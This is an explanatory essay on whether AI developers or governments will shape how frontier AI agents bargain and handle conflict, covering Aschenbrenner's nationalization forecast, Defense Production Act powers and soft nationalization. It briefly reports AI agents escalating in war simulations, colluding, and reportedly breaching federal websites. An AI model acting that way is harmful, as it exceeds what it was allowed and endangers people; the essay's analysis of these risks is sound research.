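# Military and Government Involvement in AI Development and the Influence of AI Developers on Conflict

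## What influence AI developers have over conflict between AI systems

AI conflict reduction is research and advocacy that aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to threaten, fight or bargain destructively with one another or with people. Much of it targets frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These companies choose how their systems behave, so researchers who influence those choices may be able to change how the systems handle disputes. Since 2024, governments have complicated this approach by buying frontier models for their armed forces, bargaining with companies over what the models may do, and claiming a say over the release of new ones.

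Suppose two states dispute a strait, and each defence ministry lets an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision) conduct part of the negotiation. One agent threatens a blockade. Whether the other gives way, stands firm or escalates depends on its design. Someone who wants to prevent a war has to persuade an AI company if the company made the relevant design choices, but has to change a state's security policy if the ministry made them. Arms-control experts and worried scientists have been trying to change such policies for generations, with mixed results.

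### What could go wrong, and what a designer could change

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation mainly concerned that advanced AI could cause suffering on an enormous scale, considers threats between powerful AI systems one of the most likely causes of such suffering. Its research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), covers destructive conflict, coercion and social dilemmas, which are situations where everyone would gain from cooperation but each party has a reason not to cooperate.

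War is the standard case because it destroys something both sides could have kept. If two states fight over a territory worth *d* to each, the first wins with probability *p*, and each loses *c* by fighting, then war gives the first state *pd − c* on average and the second *(1 − p)d − c*. If they agreed on the odds and drew lots instead, they would average *pd* and *(1 − p)d*, and each would be better off by *c*. Clifton follows the political scientist James Fearon on the two most plausible reasons why rational parties fight anyway. One is that each side has private information about its strength and a motive to misrepresent it. The other is that neither side can credibly promise to keep the bargain.

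AI could make promises easier to trust, since a program may be able to bind itself in ways that others can check. It could also make conflict more likely if two agents each rush to lock in a threat before the other does, like drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels.

*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) argues that intelligence alone may not be enough for AI systems to avoid conflict. In the Cuban Missile Crisis, neither government wanted nuclear war, but even a more intelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could still have held incompatible ideas of an acceptable deal. Agents trained separately by different developers may also differ on what deals are acceptable. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported some experimental support for this concern in a 2021 overview of its work. Researchers tested a learning algorithm whose agents cooperate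 well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They then used a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. When they paired agents from separate training runs, as a stand-in for separate developers, the agents often reached outcomes that were worse for both than an available alternative.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with language models in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old, and they shared a goal, so the experiment didn't involve bargaining. But it does isolate the effect of a training choice, since copies of the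 same base model usually failed to coordinate after being trained on different conventions, each reasonable on its own.

Hammond and colleagues call that kind of failure miscoordination. They use "conflict" only for cases where agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have left someone better off and no one worse off. Their third category is collusion, where agents cooperate and people would rather they did not. An agent that is good at making deals could also be good at price-fixing. On military uses, they cite a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight simulated nations. All five language models escalated in some form, even when they had peaceful options.

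The proposed remedies differ in how much they depend on AI developers. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* sorts its technical measures into three groups: tools that let agents inspect one another or make conditional commitments, methods for learning what an agent's overseers really want from a negotiation, and training environments that do not reward spite. All of these require access to the agent's training or inner workings, or at least to the software around it. Other measures that Hammond and colleagues discuss, such as legal duties of human oversight over nuclear decisions, depend more on legislators than on engineers.

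The Center also says that its technical measures do not address overseers who order their systems into a clearly unjustified conflict. That situation is unlikely to arise at a company selling office software, but it may be the main concern with a ministry that wants its agent to make threats.

### Why researchers chose to work through developers

Developer-centered leverage is influence over AI conflict that a person gains by changing what AI developers do. Part of its appeal is scale. Hammond and colleagues point out that software copies easily, so developers can spread the vast cost of one training run over millions of instances. Any disposition the model acquires during that run is copied too. One decision about how a model responds to threats could therefore shape an enormous number of later negotiations, which is also why a bad decision would do so much harm.

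An agreement between AI developers would require convincing few people by the standards of international politics. Torges expects the relevant developers to be few and well known to one another, so finding partners would take almost no effort. Enforcement might also be easy, because if two companies agree on compatible bargaining rules, a company that departs from them exposes its own systems to failed negotiations. A disarmament treaty is harder to enforce because a party can gain by cheating.

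Developers who choose a bargaining rule years before anyone uses it cannot easily tell whom it will favour, but they can see that a catastrophic war would be bad for all of them. Torges thinks this ignorance makes agreement easier. A government already in a crisis over a strait can more easily tell which rules would favour it.

Acting early also keeps options open. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives the example of a company that forbids its AI to change its own values without human approval. This rule is mostly prudent, but if a war had killed everyone who could give approval, it would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal, a harmless extra aim that draws threats away from what its owner values. The company could avoid this problem by writing a one-line exception in advance.

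In 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a statement whose signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They asked for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Senior staff of rival missile programmes would probably not make a similar joint request. However, the statement concerns the speed of AI research, so it is little evidence of whether its signatories would accept a particular design for bargaining agents. They also addressed their request to the US government, so even sympathetic developers seem to think that they need the state for some of this.

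A security establishment (a state's armed forces, defence ministry, intelligence agencies and the officials who direct them) offers a reformer few of these openings. Its officials plan against named adversaries, often in secret. They may value a credible threat and see a proposal to soften it as a concession. Even if the ministry accepts a change, it may still need approval from political leaders, who want to know what the rival state will do. Torges is fairly hopeful about a small group of private developers that understand the stakes, but expects competing national projects to be far more reluctant to join forces.

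Developers may still not cooperate. Torges does not expect them to succeed by default, because in a close race each company may commit to its choices before it sees what the other has done. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, argue that governance below the state level falls short when the private rewards of harmful conduct outweigh the social disapproval, and they expect AI to be such a case. Hammond and colleagues similarly worry that remedies that alter agents' objectives are unlikely to help if self-interested companies develop their agents independently and see no gain in the change.

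The effort is also small. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the organisation held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do to make such bargaining methods more likely, and outside participants pressed for clearer concepts and for tests that catch unambiguously bad behaviour in models. DiGiovanni's April agenda includes a "pitch" to technical staff who decide on training and deployment, limited to precautions that take little effort. By summer, the Center reported that very limited capacity was holding the work back. As of 2026, using developers' influence in this way looks more like a well-argued plan than something that has changed products.

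### The four layers of agent design

Agent design, the set of choices that determine how an AI system behaves, has at least four layers, and different people can control each one. Saying that a company or a ministry "controls" an agent is therefore too vague to identify whom one has to persuade.

Training shapes a model's general dispositions through data, rewards and, at some companies, a written specification of how the model should act. A developer could use training to discourage spite or teach a consistent approach to threats. DiGiovanni's examples in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) include training the model further to install a surrogate goal, and writing norms of impartial bargaining into a specification that outsiders can audit.

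Built-in safeguards stop the system from doing certain things, whatever the user asks. Some are filters and monitors that run beside the model. Others are refusals the developer has trained into it, so safeguards and training overlap. In the strait example, a safeguard might block the agent from issuing an ultimatum until a human confirms it.

When an agent starts work, it receives instructions that describe its role, aims and limits, usually in ordinary language. Torges suggests that developers could agree on common guidelines for high-stakes bargaining and include them in these instructions. The customer normally writes instructions too, and can build software that controls when the model is used and what happens to its answers. For example, a ministry without access to the training process can still tell its agent never to accept less than half of the shipping lanes.

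The usage policy is a set of contract terms that say what a customer may not do with a model. It binds the customer but does not change the agent's dispositions, so it works only if the company can detect a breach and is willing to act on it. A ban on some military uses could keep an agent out of the strait altogether, but it would not improve the agent's conduct once the ministry had deployed it there.

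Different parties can control different layers. A ministry may write all of a model's instructions, but the model's dispositions still come from training that the ministry may never have seen. A company that gives up its usage policy may still have shaped how the model reasons about threats. Each party's influence also depends heavily on who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A customer that reaches the model only through the company's servers has to work with what the company provides, while one with the weights and enough expertise can retrain the model and remove its safeguards.

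### Five degrees of state control

States can stand in quite different relations to these layers. The table runs from the loosest relation to the tightest.

| The state as | What it does | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | Buys a model on standard terms and writes its own instructions | Training, safeguards and usage policy |
| Customer that sets terms | Uses its buying power to rewrite the usage policy, or to obtain a government-tuned model (a version for official users, usually with fewer refusals) | Training of the underlying model, and every version for other customers |
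| Gatekeeper over release | Examines new models and can delay, restrict or block them | The design, within the limits of what officials will let through |
| Director of development | Orders what the company builds and with which safeguards, while private shareholders keep the company | Engineering details and whatever the orders leave open |
| Owner | Holds the models and facilities and employs the people who work on them | Nothing as a company, though its former staff may carry on the work |

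Only the last row is nationalization in the usual sense, a transfer of private assets or development to the state. Writers use "soft nationalization" for growing state control through law, contracts and pressure without a change of ownership. The term can cover every row between the first and the last.

Closer government involvement with an AI developer does not always bring more influence over how the developer's agents behave. A government that controls model releases may delay all of a company's models because they could help hackers, without examining how they bargain. A defence ministry that only sets contract terms may redesign its own agents in detail while the version sold to everyone else stays the same. The US Department of Defense became a customer of four frontier AI companies when it signed contracts with them in 2025, but the signing alone does not show how much influence it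 gained over the design of their models.

### The return argument

The return argument holds that state control over agent design would turn AI conflict reduction back into the old task of persuading security establishments. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. States will control the agent design of the most capable AI systems.
2. That control will displace developers' choices on the points that bear on conflict.
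3. Security establishments are as hard to persuade as they were before.
4. So the advantage of working through developers is lost.

The argument is easy to overstate because "control" can mean different things in different premises. States will quite plausibly have some control over frontier AI, if being a large customer or a gatekeeper counts. A state that owns the laboratory will also plausibly override its engineers. But the conclusion follows only if the same degree of control is both likely and strong enough to displace developers' choices. The argument also assumes that developers had a real advantage to begin with.

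Forecasts of nationalization, and the ways governments have used their power over model releases, help show how much control states will take. Whether that control displaces developers' choices depends partly on contracts, including the terms of military use disputed by Anthropic and the Pentagon. It also depends on whether a government changes only its own version of a model or the public commercial version too, and on whether a disposition from training survives retuning for military work.

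The best evidence on how difficult persuasion is comes from history. Clifton proposed in 2020 that researchers study whether formal work had ever influenced critical decisions, with Cold War game theory as a leading example. Clifton also warned that naive models of rationality may have done harm in that case. The question was therefore open before frontier companies had defence ministries as major customers.

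People who take the problem seriously hold four broad views. Some expect states to take over the design of frontier systems, because governments will not leave a technology this important to military power in private hands. Others expect companies to keep designing them, because governments cannot easily replace their engineers, computing facilities and worldwide market. A third group thinks state control would make conflict easier to prevent, because a government can set rules for its whole industry and negotiate with rival states, which competing firms cannot do. A fourth group doubts that developers would lose much influence under state control, because competitors and customers already limit what a company can build into its agents.

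## The case that governments will take over frontier AI development

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a government takeover. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work). If he is right, the first premise of the return argument will come true within a couple of years.

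### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with the military value of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He expects it to make the entire US arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He finds it absurd that a government would leave its development to a San Francisco start-up, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

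Aschenbrenner's next argument is espionage, which he suggests might be enough on its own to require a state project. A spy who copies a model's weights has the whole system, and he doubts that any private company could withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence. Adequate security would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and physical protection of data centres, much of which only a government can provide.

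Aschenbrenner also warns that a chief executive with sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have kept the US military in check for a very long time, he argues, while the special governance structures of AI companies failed at their first test. He doesn't trust competing firms to slow down when it matters. Safety tests of a new system might look ambiguous just as intelligence reports show that China has stolen the current one, and someone would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. He isn't confident that officials would decide well, but he prefers them to a start-up with rivals.

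These are reasons why a government *should* step in, but Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction, which also depends on officials being persuaded. He expects their views to change as quickly as they did in the spring of 2020. In late February most American leaders were still playing down covid, and a few weeks later Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP to deal with it. In his scenario for AI, capabilities jump, leading scientists converge on the view that AGI is close, and then something frightening happens, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own. Around 2026 or 2027 the mood in Washington turns sombre. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, the leading companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

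A slow start would not prove him wrong, since more than two years passed between Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt and the launch of a full-scale American bomb programme.

The project need not involve legal nationalization. Aschenbrenner thinks the companies could end up like Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or enter a joint venture with cloud providers and the government. He notes that even this would be unusually private for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one. Allowing for several arrangements makes the forecast more plausible but harder to check. It is fair to count the forecast as correct if the government directs development or owns the laboratory. If buying models or screening their release also counted, almost any outcome would confirm it.

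### How the forecast compares with events to December 2026

Aschenbrenner correctly expected enormous spending on AI but was wrong about who would pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) reports that forecasters expect AI-related investment to pass $1 trillion worldwide in 2026, with close to $600 billion of it in the United States. Most of the visible money is private. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone spent about $420 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. Aschenbrenner expected a national project partly because he thought investment on such a scale would probably have to involve Congress, and the amount of private spending weakens that argument.

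Something like his frightening event has happened too. In September 2026 journalists asked President Trump about reports that OpenAI's agents had breached federal government websites. He answered that the companies could face penalties they would find unacceptable, but that he did not have to destroy the industry (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In the same interview he told TIME (2026) that regulation can put companies out of business and that "we're winning against the world by a lot". He said no when asked directly whether he would nationalize the frontier laboratories. A president who believes that private companies are winning the race has little reason to merge them.

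The Pentagon describes AI development as a race but has not proposed to run the laboratories. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which the Secretary of Defense takes an "AI arms race" for granted. The quoted sentence is about architecture, though, and calls for systems whose components the military can replace "at commercial velocity". That sounds more like a customer who wants to switch suppliers easily than a department preparing to build one national model.

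Aschenbrenner expected the project to begin between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too early to call his forecast wrong. But his covid analogy implies that the change will look unlikely until shortly before it comes. The analogy therefore can't help anyone in December 2026 judge whether a government is about to act or never will.

### The Manhattan Project proposal in Congress

A few months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2024), an official bipartisan panel that advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of 32 recommendations in its annual report was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

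The Commission proposed giving the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Companies hesitate to build huge facilities for a customer whose budget may disappear after a year, and a longer commitment reduces that risk. The Commission also proposed that the Secretary of Defense assign items in the AI ecosystem a "DX" rating, the highest priority rating in US defence procurement. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all lower-rated and commercial ones.

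Both steps leave private companies to build the systems. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Tong, Reuters) reports that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategies. The Manhattan Project comparison therefore suggests more state control than the recommendation contains. As written, the plan would make the government a very large customer with priority over others. Whether the government also directed development would depend on what officials wrote into the contracts, which the recommendation does not specify.

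The proposal had critics from the first day. In The Obsolete Newsletter, a freelance journalist accused the Commission of calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Two commissioners were still discussing it with Axios (2025) the following February, but by the next annual report the Commission had other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. None of the federal arrangements with AI firms that the Congressional Research Service described in August 2026 resembles a national race to AGI.

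### The argument from espionage

Spying is central to Aschenbrenner's case, but the Commission's recommendation does not mention it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the problem in much more detail. It discusses the physical security of data centres, hardware and software supply chains, the energy supply, and side channels, which are unintended signals such as power use or radio emissions that can reveal what a machine is doing. It then covers the developers' staff and networks, control of the AI itself, and the chain of command above it. Harris and Harris redacted parts of the published report and randomized the length of the gaps so that nobody could guess the missing words.

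The case for the state rests largely on the breadth of that list. An AI company can tighten its access rules in a week, but it can't check its employees against intelligence files or protect its buildings with an army. It may also have no way to find out whether a foreign intelligence service has tampered with a component several suppliers back. Because a thief needs only one way in, securing most of the chain may achieve little.

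This supports government *protection* more directly than government *design*. The military can guard a data centre without deciding how the model inside should respond to a threat, and Harris and Harris discuss project ownership separately. Still, heavy protection would change who can influence the design. Vetting would exclude some researchers, and secrecy would keep out academics and non-profit groups that now test models or propose changes to them. Secrecy would also make it harder for a rival to inspect an agent's commitments, and several proposals for reducing AI conflict depend on such inspection.

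### How a takeover could work in law

The Defense Production Act, a 1950 US law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, is the most obvious legal tool. Its current powers mostly concern orders and supplies, and do not include a general power to seize companies. The original Act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

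Under the priorities power, the government can place a rated order that a capable supplier must normally accept and fill ahead of others. A DO order takes precedence over commercial orders, and a DX order takes precedence over both. If a manufacturer has promised its next 50,000 AI chips to OpenAI and the Defense Department places a DX order for the same number, the manufacturer has to fill the DX order first. The manufacturer is still paid, and the Act shields it from damages for breaking its promise to OpenAI.

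The allocation power is broader and covers materials, services and facilities. Under the implementing regulations, officials can tell a business to set capacity aside for defence orders. They can also direct it to stop using a material for one purpose and use it for another, or limit how much anyone may put to a particular use.

With these powers, a government could end private frontier training without buying any shares in the developers. Officials might order cloud providers to reserve their largest clusters for a national project, then cap the computing power available for any commercial training run. Anthropic would keep its owners, staff and existing models, and it could still sell those models, rewrite their instructions and probably retrain them lightly. But it could not train a much larger successor, and the most capable agents would soon come from the state's project.

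The Act limits such control of the civilian market. The president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defence needs without disrupting the market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. Advanced AI chips could plausibly meet both conditions in a crisis, but those findings would be harder to defend when the military can buy all the computing power it wants.

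Lawyers can disagree about how the Act applies to AI because Congress wrote it with factories in mind. Under a broad reading, the president may do what he deems "necessary or appropriate" for national defence, and "services" and "facilities" are wide enough to include model training and data centres. A narrower reading relies on the regulations, which let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. That leaves open whether a model without its usual refusals is a new product or one the company already supplies, and whether a usage policy is a regular term of sale. These questions became practical in 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. An order to retrain a model might also meet free-speech objections that an order for chips would not.

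The government's legal position is therefore stronger over hardware than over model behaviour, so it could more easily stop a company from training its next model than compel it to give that model a particular disposition. Congress could settle many of these legal doubts with a new statute, and might do so quickly after a serious enough shock.

The Act can also help private companies grow. The think tank IFP points out that officials could use the priorities power to get gas turbines and transformers to data centre builders sooner. It also suggests using the Act's lending powers to speed up permits while requiring better security. This would address part of the espionage argument while leaving companies in charge of their models.

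### What people meant by nationalization in 2026

In 2026 politicians and executives began to talk openly about public ownership of AI companies. Most of them wanted the public to share in the profits, which was a different reason from Aschenbrenner's.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most far-reaching proposal from a legislator in June, when he called for a one-time 50% tax on top AI companies, payable in stock. According to the Congressional Research Service, a similar Senate bill, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would require certain companies to transfer half their equity to a public fund overseen by a seven-member commission. The government would gain votes and board seats, and the fund would eventually make payments to the public. The Service notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional.

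Days after Sanders spoke, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in major AI companies. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the possible targets. Trump said he had already discussed the idea with AI executives, but *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter who said the idea surprised some of the leading firms.

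OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had less reason to be surprised, because he had first raised the idea of shares in OpenAI with Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS reporting cited in Raw Story's *Trump 'blindsided' AI companies with bizarre plan to grab ownership stake*. OpenAI then proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in an April 2026 policy paper. Axios reported in June 2026 that people in the industry had in mind stakes of 1% to 5%. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman was suggesting 5% from each of the leading companies. Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in Anthropic. Altman's plan would make the government a small shareholder, which is far from a state-led project, and could make a harsher intervention less attractive.

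Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, made a forecast about the nationalization of AI companies. Constantin (2026), in *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50%*, reports two versions of it. In one, full nationalization happens within two years, and in the other, it becomes the mainstream position of the American left in that time. The second is a much weaker claim, since a party can hold a position for decades without enacting it. Karp had reportedly spent six months warning AI executives that momentum favoured the people who want to nationalize their companies, so the forecast also served as advice to the industry.

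At least some people on the left want to go further than Sanders. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, called in November for expropriating AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. This motive is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's, and a government that acted on it might take over a laboratory to keep its models out of war.

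By December 2026 the federal government had bought stakes in Intel and several quantum computing companies, but it had not taken a US frontier AI company into public ownership. When TIME asked Trump in September about taking shares instead of nationalizing, he answered, "I might." The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had released no details by July. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, opposed nationalization, which he saw as a step towards fusing corporations with the state.

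### Whether state ownership would end developers' influence

If Aschenbrenner's project went ahead in full, working through AI developers would lose most of its value in the United States. Outside researchers could no longer take a proposal to whichever company was most receptive, because there would be one laboratory with one chain of command. A merger would remove the danger that American agents from different companies fail to reach a deal, but the project could still fail to reach one with its foreign rivals, where agreement is hardest.

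The other arrangements under discussion would leave developers more say over design.

| Arrangement | What the state would hold | Likely power over agent design |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's 5% stake, as Moon reports it | A small share of the profits | Little, unless the shares carry special rights |
| The Senate bill that the Congressional Research Service describes | Half the equity, with votes and board seats | Substantial, if the public directors choose to use it |
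| A golden share, like the one Washington holds in U.S. Steel | A veto over certain major decisions, with little or no equity | Could block some plans, but would be a clumsy way to write new ones |
| DX-rated orders and allocation of computing power | First claim on chips and data centres | Decides who can train, and only indirectly how |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Effective control of a merged laboratory | Nearly complete, though researchers still do the detailed work |

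A government that owned a small stake in an AI company might oversee it more leniently. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) gives the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. Because the government would profit from the company's growth, officials might hesitate to impose costly design changes, including ones that made AI agents less prone to conflict.

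The return argument also depends on the security establishment in particular taking control. A commission running a wealth fund answers to different people from a defence ministry, and might not share the ministry's attachment to credible threats. Aschenbrenner's version meets this condition because national defence is the whole reason for his project. A fund that exists to send payments to citizens probably doesn't meet it.

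A defence project would still need people who know how to train frontier models, and nearly all of them work for AI companies. Aschenbrenner expects the core team to number only a few hundred. If those researchers already had a tested method for discouraging spite in bargaining, they could bring it with them, and their superiors might treat it as a technical detail and leave it alone. The researchers would have less freedom over anything that visibly weakened a threat. Someone who takes the forecast seriously therefore has reason to work on training methods and shared technical habits now, and less reason to rely on usage policies, which a new owner could cancel immediately.

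Private developers might regain a role later. Aschenbrenner expects companies to pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built the B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. By then they would be adapting systems that a defence project had trained, so researchers who wanted to change how those systems bargain would be starting with dispositions chosen for war.

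## The case that companies will keep designing the systems

A government can get a great deal from an AI company without taking over its laboratory. People who expect companies to keep designing frontier systems agree with Aschenbrenner that officials will work more closely with the industry as AI matters more to national security. But they expect officials to use contracts, rules and pressure, and to leave the technical work to the companies. Researchers who want AI agents to be less prone to conflict could then still make progress by persuading developers, although a developer might no longer make the final decision.

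### Why soft nationalization may be likelier than a merger

The soft nationalization forecast, made in 2024 in direct response to Aschenbrenner's, is that the US government is unlikely to consolidate frontier AI under public ownership, partly because the industry is so large. It already had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, which makes it unlike nuclear research or anything else a state has nationalized. Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion and had built their plans around their AI laboratories, so a government could not easily buy one of these companies whole or separate its AI laboratory from the rest.

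Shareholders would lose heavily from a government takeover, and the companies would fight it in court and in Congress. American policymakers have also tended to favor private provision since the 1980s. Many of them believe that competition put the United States ahead in AI, and would worry that a merger would lose that lead.

The argument from size works better for Google than for OpenAI or Anthropic, because a government could take over either of those without breaking up a search engine. The other reasons assume a fairly calm government. One critic of the forecast objected that if officials became seriously afraid of superintelligence, they would find a way around the legal and economic obstacles. The proponents replied that officials are well behind AI researchers in taking superintelligence seriously. They argued that if catching up takes three to five years, the government will try milder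 measures first, and how well those work will help determine whether it goes further. That is a sensible answer, but it makes the forecast partly a claim about the order of events, since a takeover could still follow the milder measures.

The proponents list thirteen groups of policy levers, each with mild and severe versions. The table condenses them and adds what each could change in an agent's design.

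| Levers | Mild version | Severe version | Effect on agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and management | Companies report incidents and key figures | Government approves or appoints top executives | None directly at first, potentially everything later |
| Joint projects | A one-off contract | Key teams join a federal agency | The government's own version, then the underlying model |
| Limits on development and computing power | Companies report large training runs | A ban on training above some threshold | Whether a model exists at all |
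| Limits on customers and uses | Companies disclose major customers | A state agency distributes all advanced AI | Who runs the agent and for what purpose |
| Staff, secrecy and cybersecurity | Security clearances and outside audits | Government employs key researchers and classifies their work | Who can take part in the design |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal agency holds an off switch | Safeguards |
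| Ownership and profits | Special taxes or a minority stake | Full acquisition | Little at first, potentially everything later |

Most of these government powers determine who may build, buy or study a model, and few affect how the model tends to behave. Even if an agency vetted and approved every one of a company's customers, the company would still have chosen how the model it sold them responds to threats.

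The government has more influence over design in the severe scenarios. In one, set in 2029, US intelligence learns that China is developing swarms of autonomous drones. Washington makes AI companies devote substantial resources to military work, vets their staff, restricts what they publish and puts its representatives on their boards. Shareholders still own the companies, but a government director is present when they decide how a military agent should behave. Even in the harshest scenario, the government buys only one company, a biotechnology start-up whose virus-modelling technique makes bioweapons easy to design.

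A reader of the original proposal objected that contracts and some kinds of monitoring shouldn't be called "soft nationalization", since most industries are subject to plenty of regulation, and the proponents largely agreed. The forecast is so broad that it is hard to refute. Its most useful part is the distinction between owning AI and controlling it. The proponents expect the government to want control over particular things, such as cyber operations, weapons development and China's access to the technology, and to care much less about commercial uses. The government could have that control while owning almost nothing.

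This is only partly reassuring for AI conflict reduction, because it leaves developers in charge of the agents that negotiate supply contracts but gives the state most control over those that might negotiate in a military crisis.

### Electricity, steel and the bomb

Armed forces depend on many technologies that the US government never took over. Tanks and missiles need steel, explosives and electricity, and modern forces also need computers and the internet. Private firms supply most of this, and the government is a customer, often not even the largest. (The pattern is weaker in Europe. Britain nationalized both electricity and steel after the Second World War, though mainly for economic reasons.)

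The government can leave these industries alone because it only has to protect the last few steps of production. A rival with plenty of electricity and a general knowledge of jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the right engineers and blueprints. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees nearly every step of their production.

The more a military has to add to a model before it is useful in war, the more frontier AI resembles electricity rather than the bomb. If the model needs secret data, special software and links to weapons, a defence ministry can guard those additions and buy the model on the open market. In 2024 there was some evidence that added software matters. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, an agent that surrounds a model with extra tools, solved 14% to 23%. But the argument gets weaker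 as models need less help, and a rival that steals a model may be able to write the extra software itself.

Unlike electricity, an AI model also has dispositions that its developer shapes. An army that buys one gets a system trained to refuse some requests and perhaps to back away from some threats. If states remain only customers, developers will have more influence over war than steelmakers ever had. This gives defence ministries a reason to want more say over their AI suppliers than over their steel suppliers.

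### The case against a Manhattan Project

Matt Chessen, a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, doubt that a secret national project would serve the national interest. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they argue that AGI would be valuable in many fields, so a country gains most by spreading it through its economy. The Manhattan Project had one product, and a programme built the same way would concentrate on inventing AGI and neglect the schools, hospitals and small firms that have to learn to use it.

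They also expect secrecy to destroy public trust. They cite nuclear power, which lost public support partly because people associated it with the bomb, though they link it to only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years. And they doubt that Washington would win the race it started, because frontier AI needs huge building projects and enormous amounts of power, and China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035.

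Chessen and Martell, however, want a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo rather than leaving AI to the market. They note that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year, or roughly $100 billion today. The new programme would fund energy, safety research, shared data and technical approaches that companies neglect. It could give the state considerable influence over design, but civilians would run it and the work would stay open to outsiders. A researcher with an idea for making agents less spiteful could take it to a university group or a grant officer as well as to a company.

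### Bostrom's open global investment model

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) makes a positive case for keeping AGI in companies. Under his proposal, investors around the world could buy shares in these companies, governments would regulate them, and the host government would promise not to seize them.

In Bostrom's most detailed example, a single American company leads the field. Foreign states can buy its shares, up to a limit of perhaps 20% for any one country. The company spreads its data centres over several countries so that no government can seize them all. Foreign states might also hold cryptographic keys, and the data centres would shut down unless enough key holders kept sending their approval. The US government could still block an unsafe product, or stop development until the company met safety standards. Bostrom's model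 also works with several competing companies, which is closer to the present situation.

Bostrom prefers this to nationalization partly because property law is old and widely understood, while a new institution for AGI would face its first test under extreme pressure. Shareholders would also have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. A rival state could buy a share of the profits, and some votes, instead of choosing between an all-out race and sabotage. Bostrom adds that a nationalized American project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. On his rough figures, even if every American had an equal stake in it, global inequality in ownership would be higher than it is for shares today, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.96 against 0.90 to 0.92. (A Gini of 1 means that one person owns everything.)

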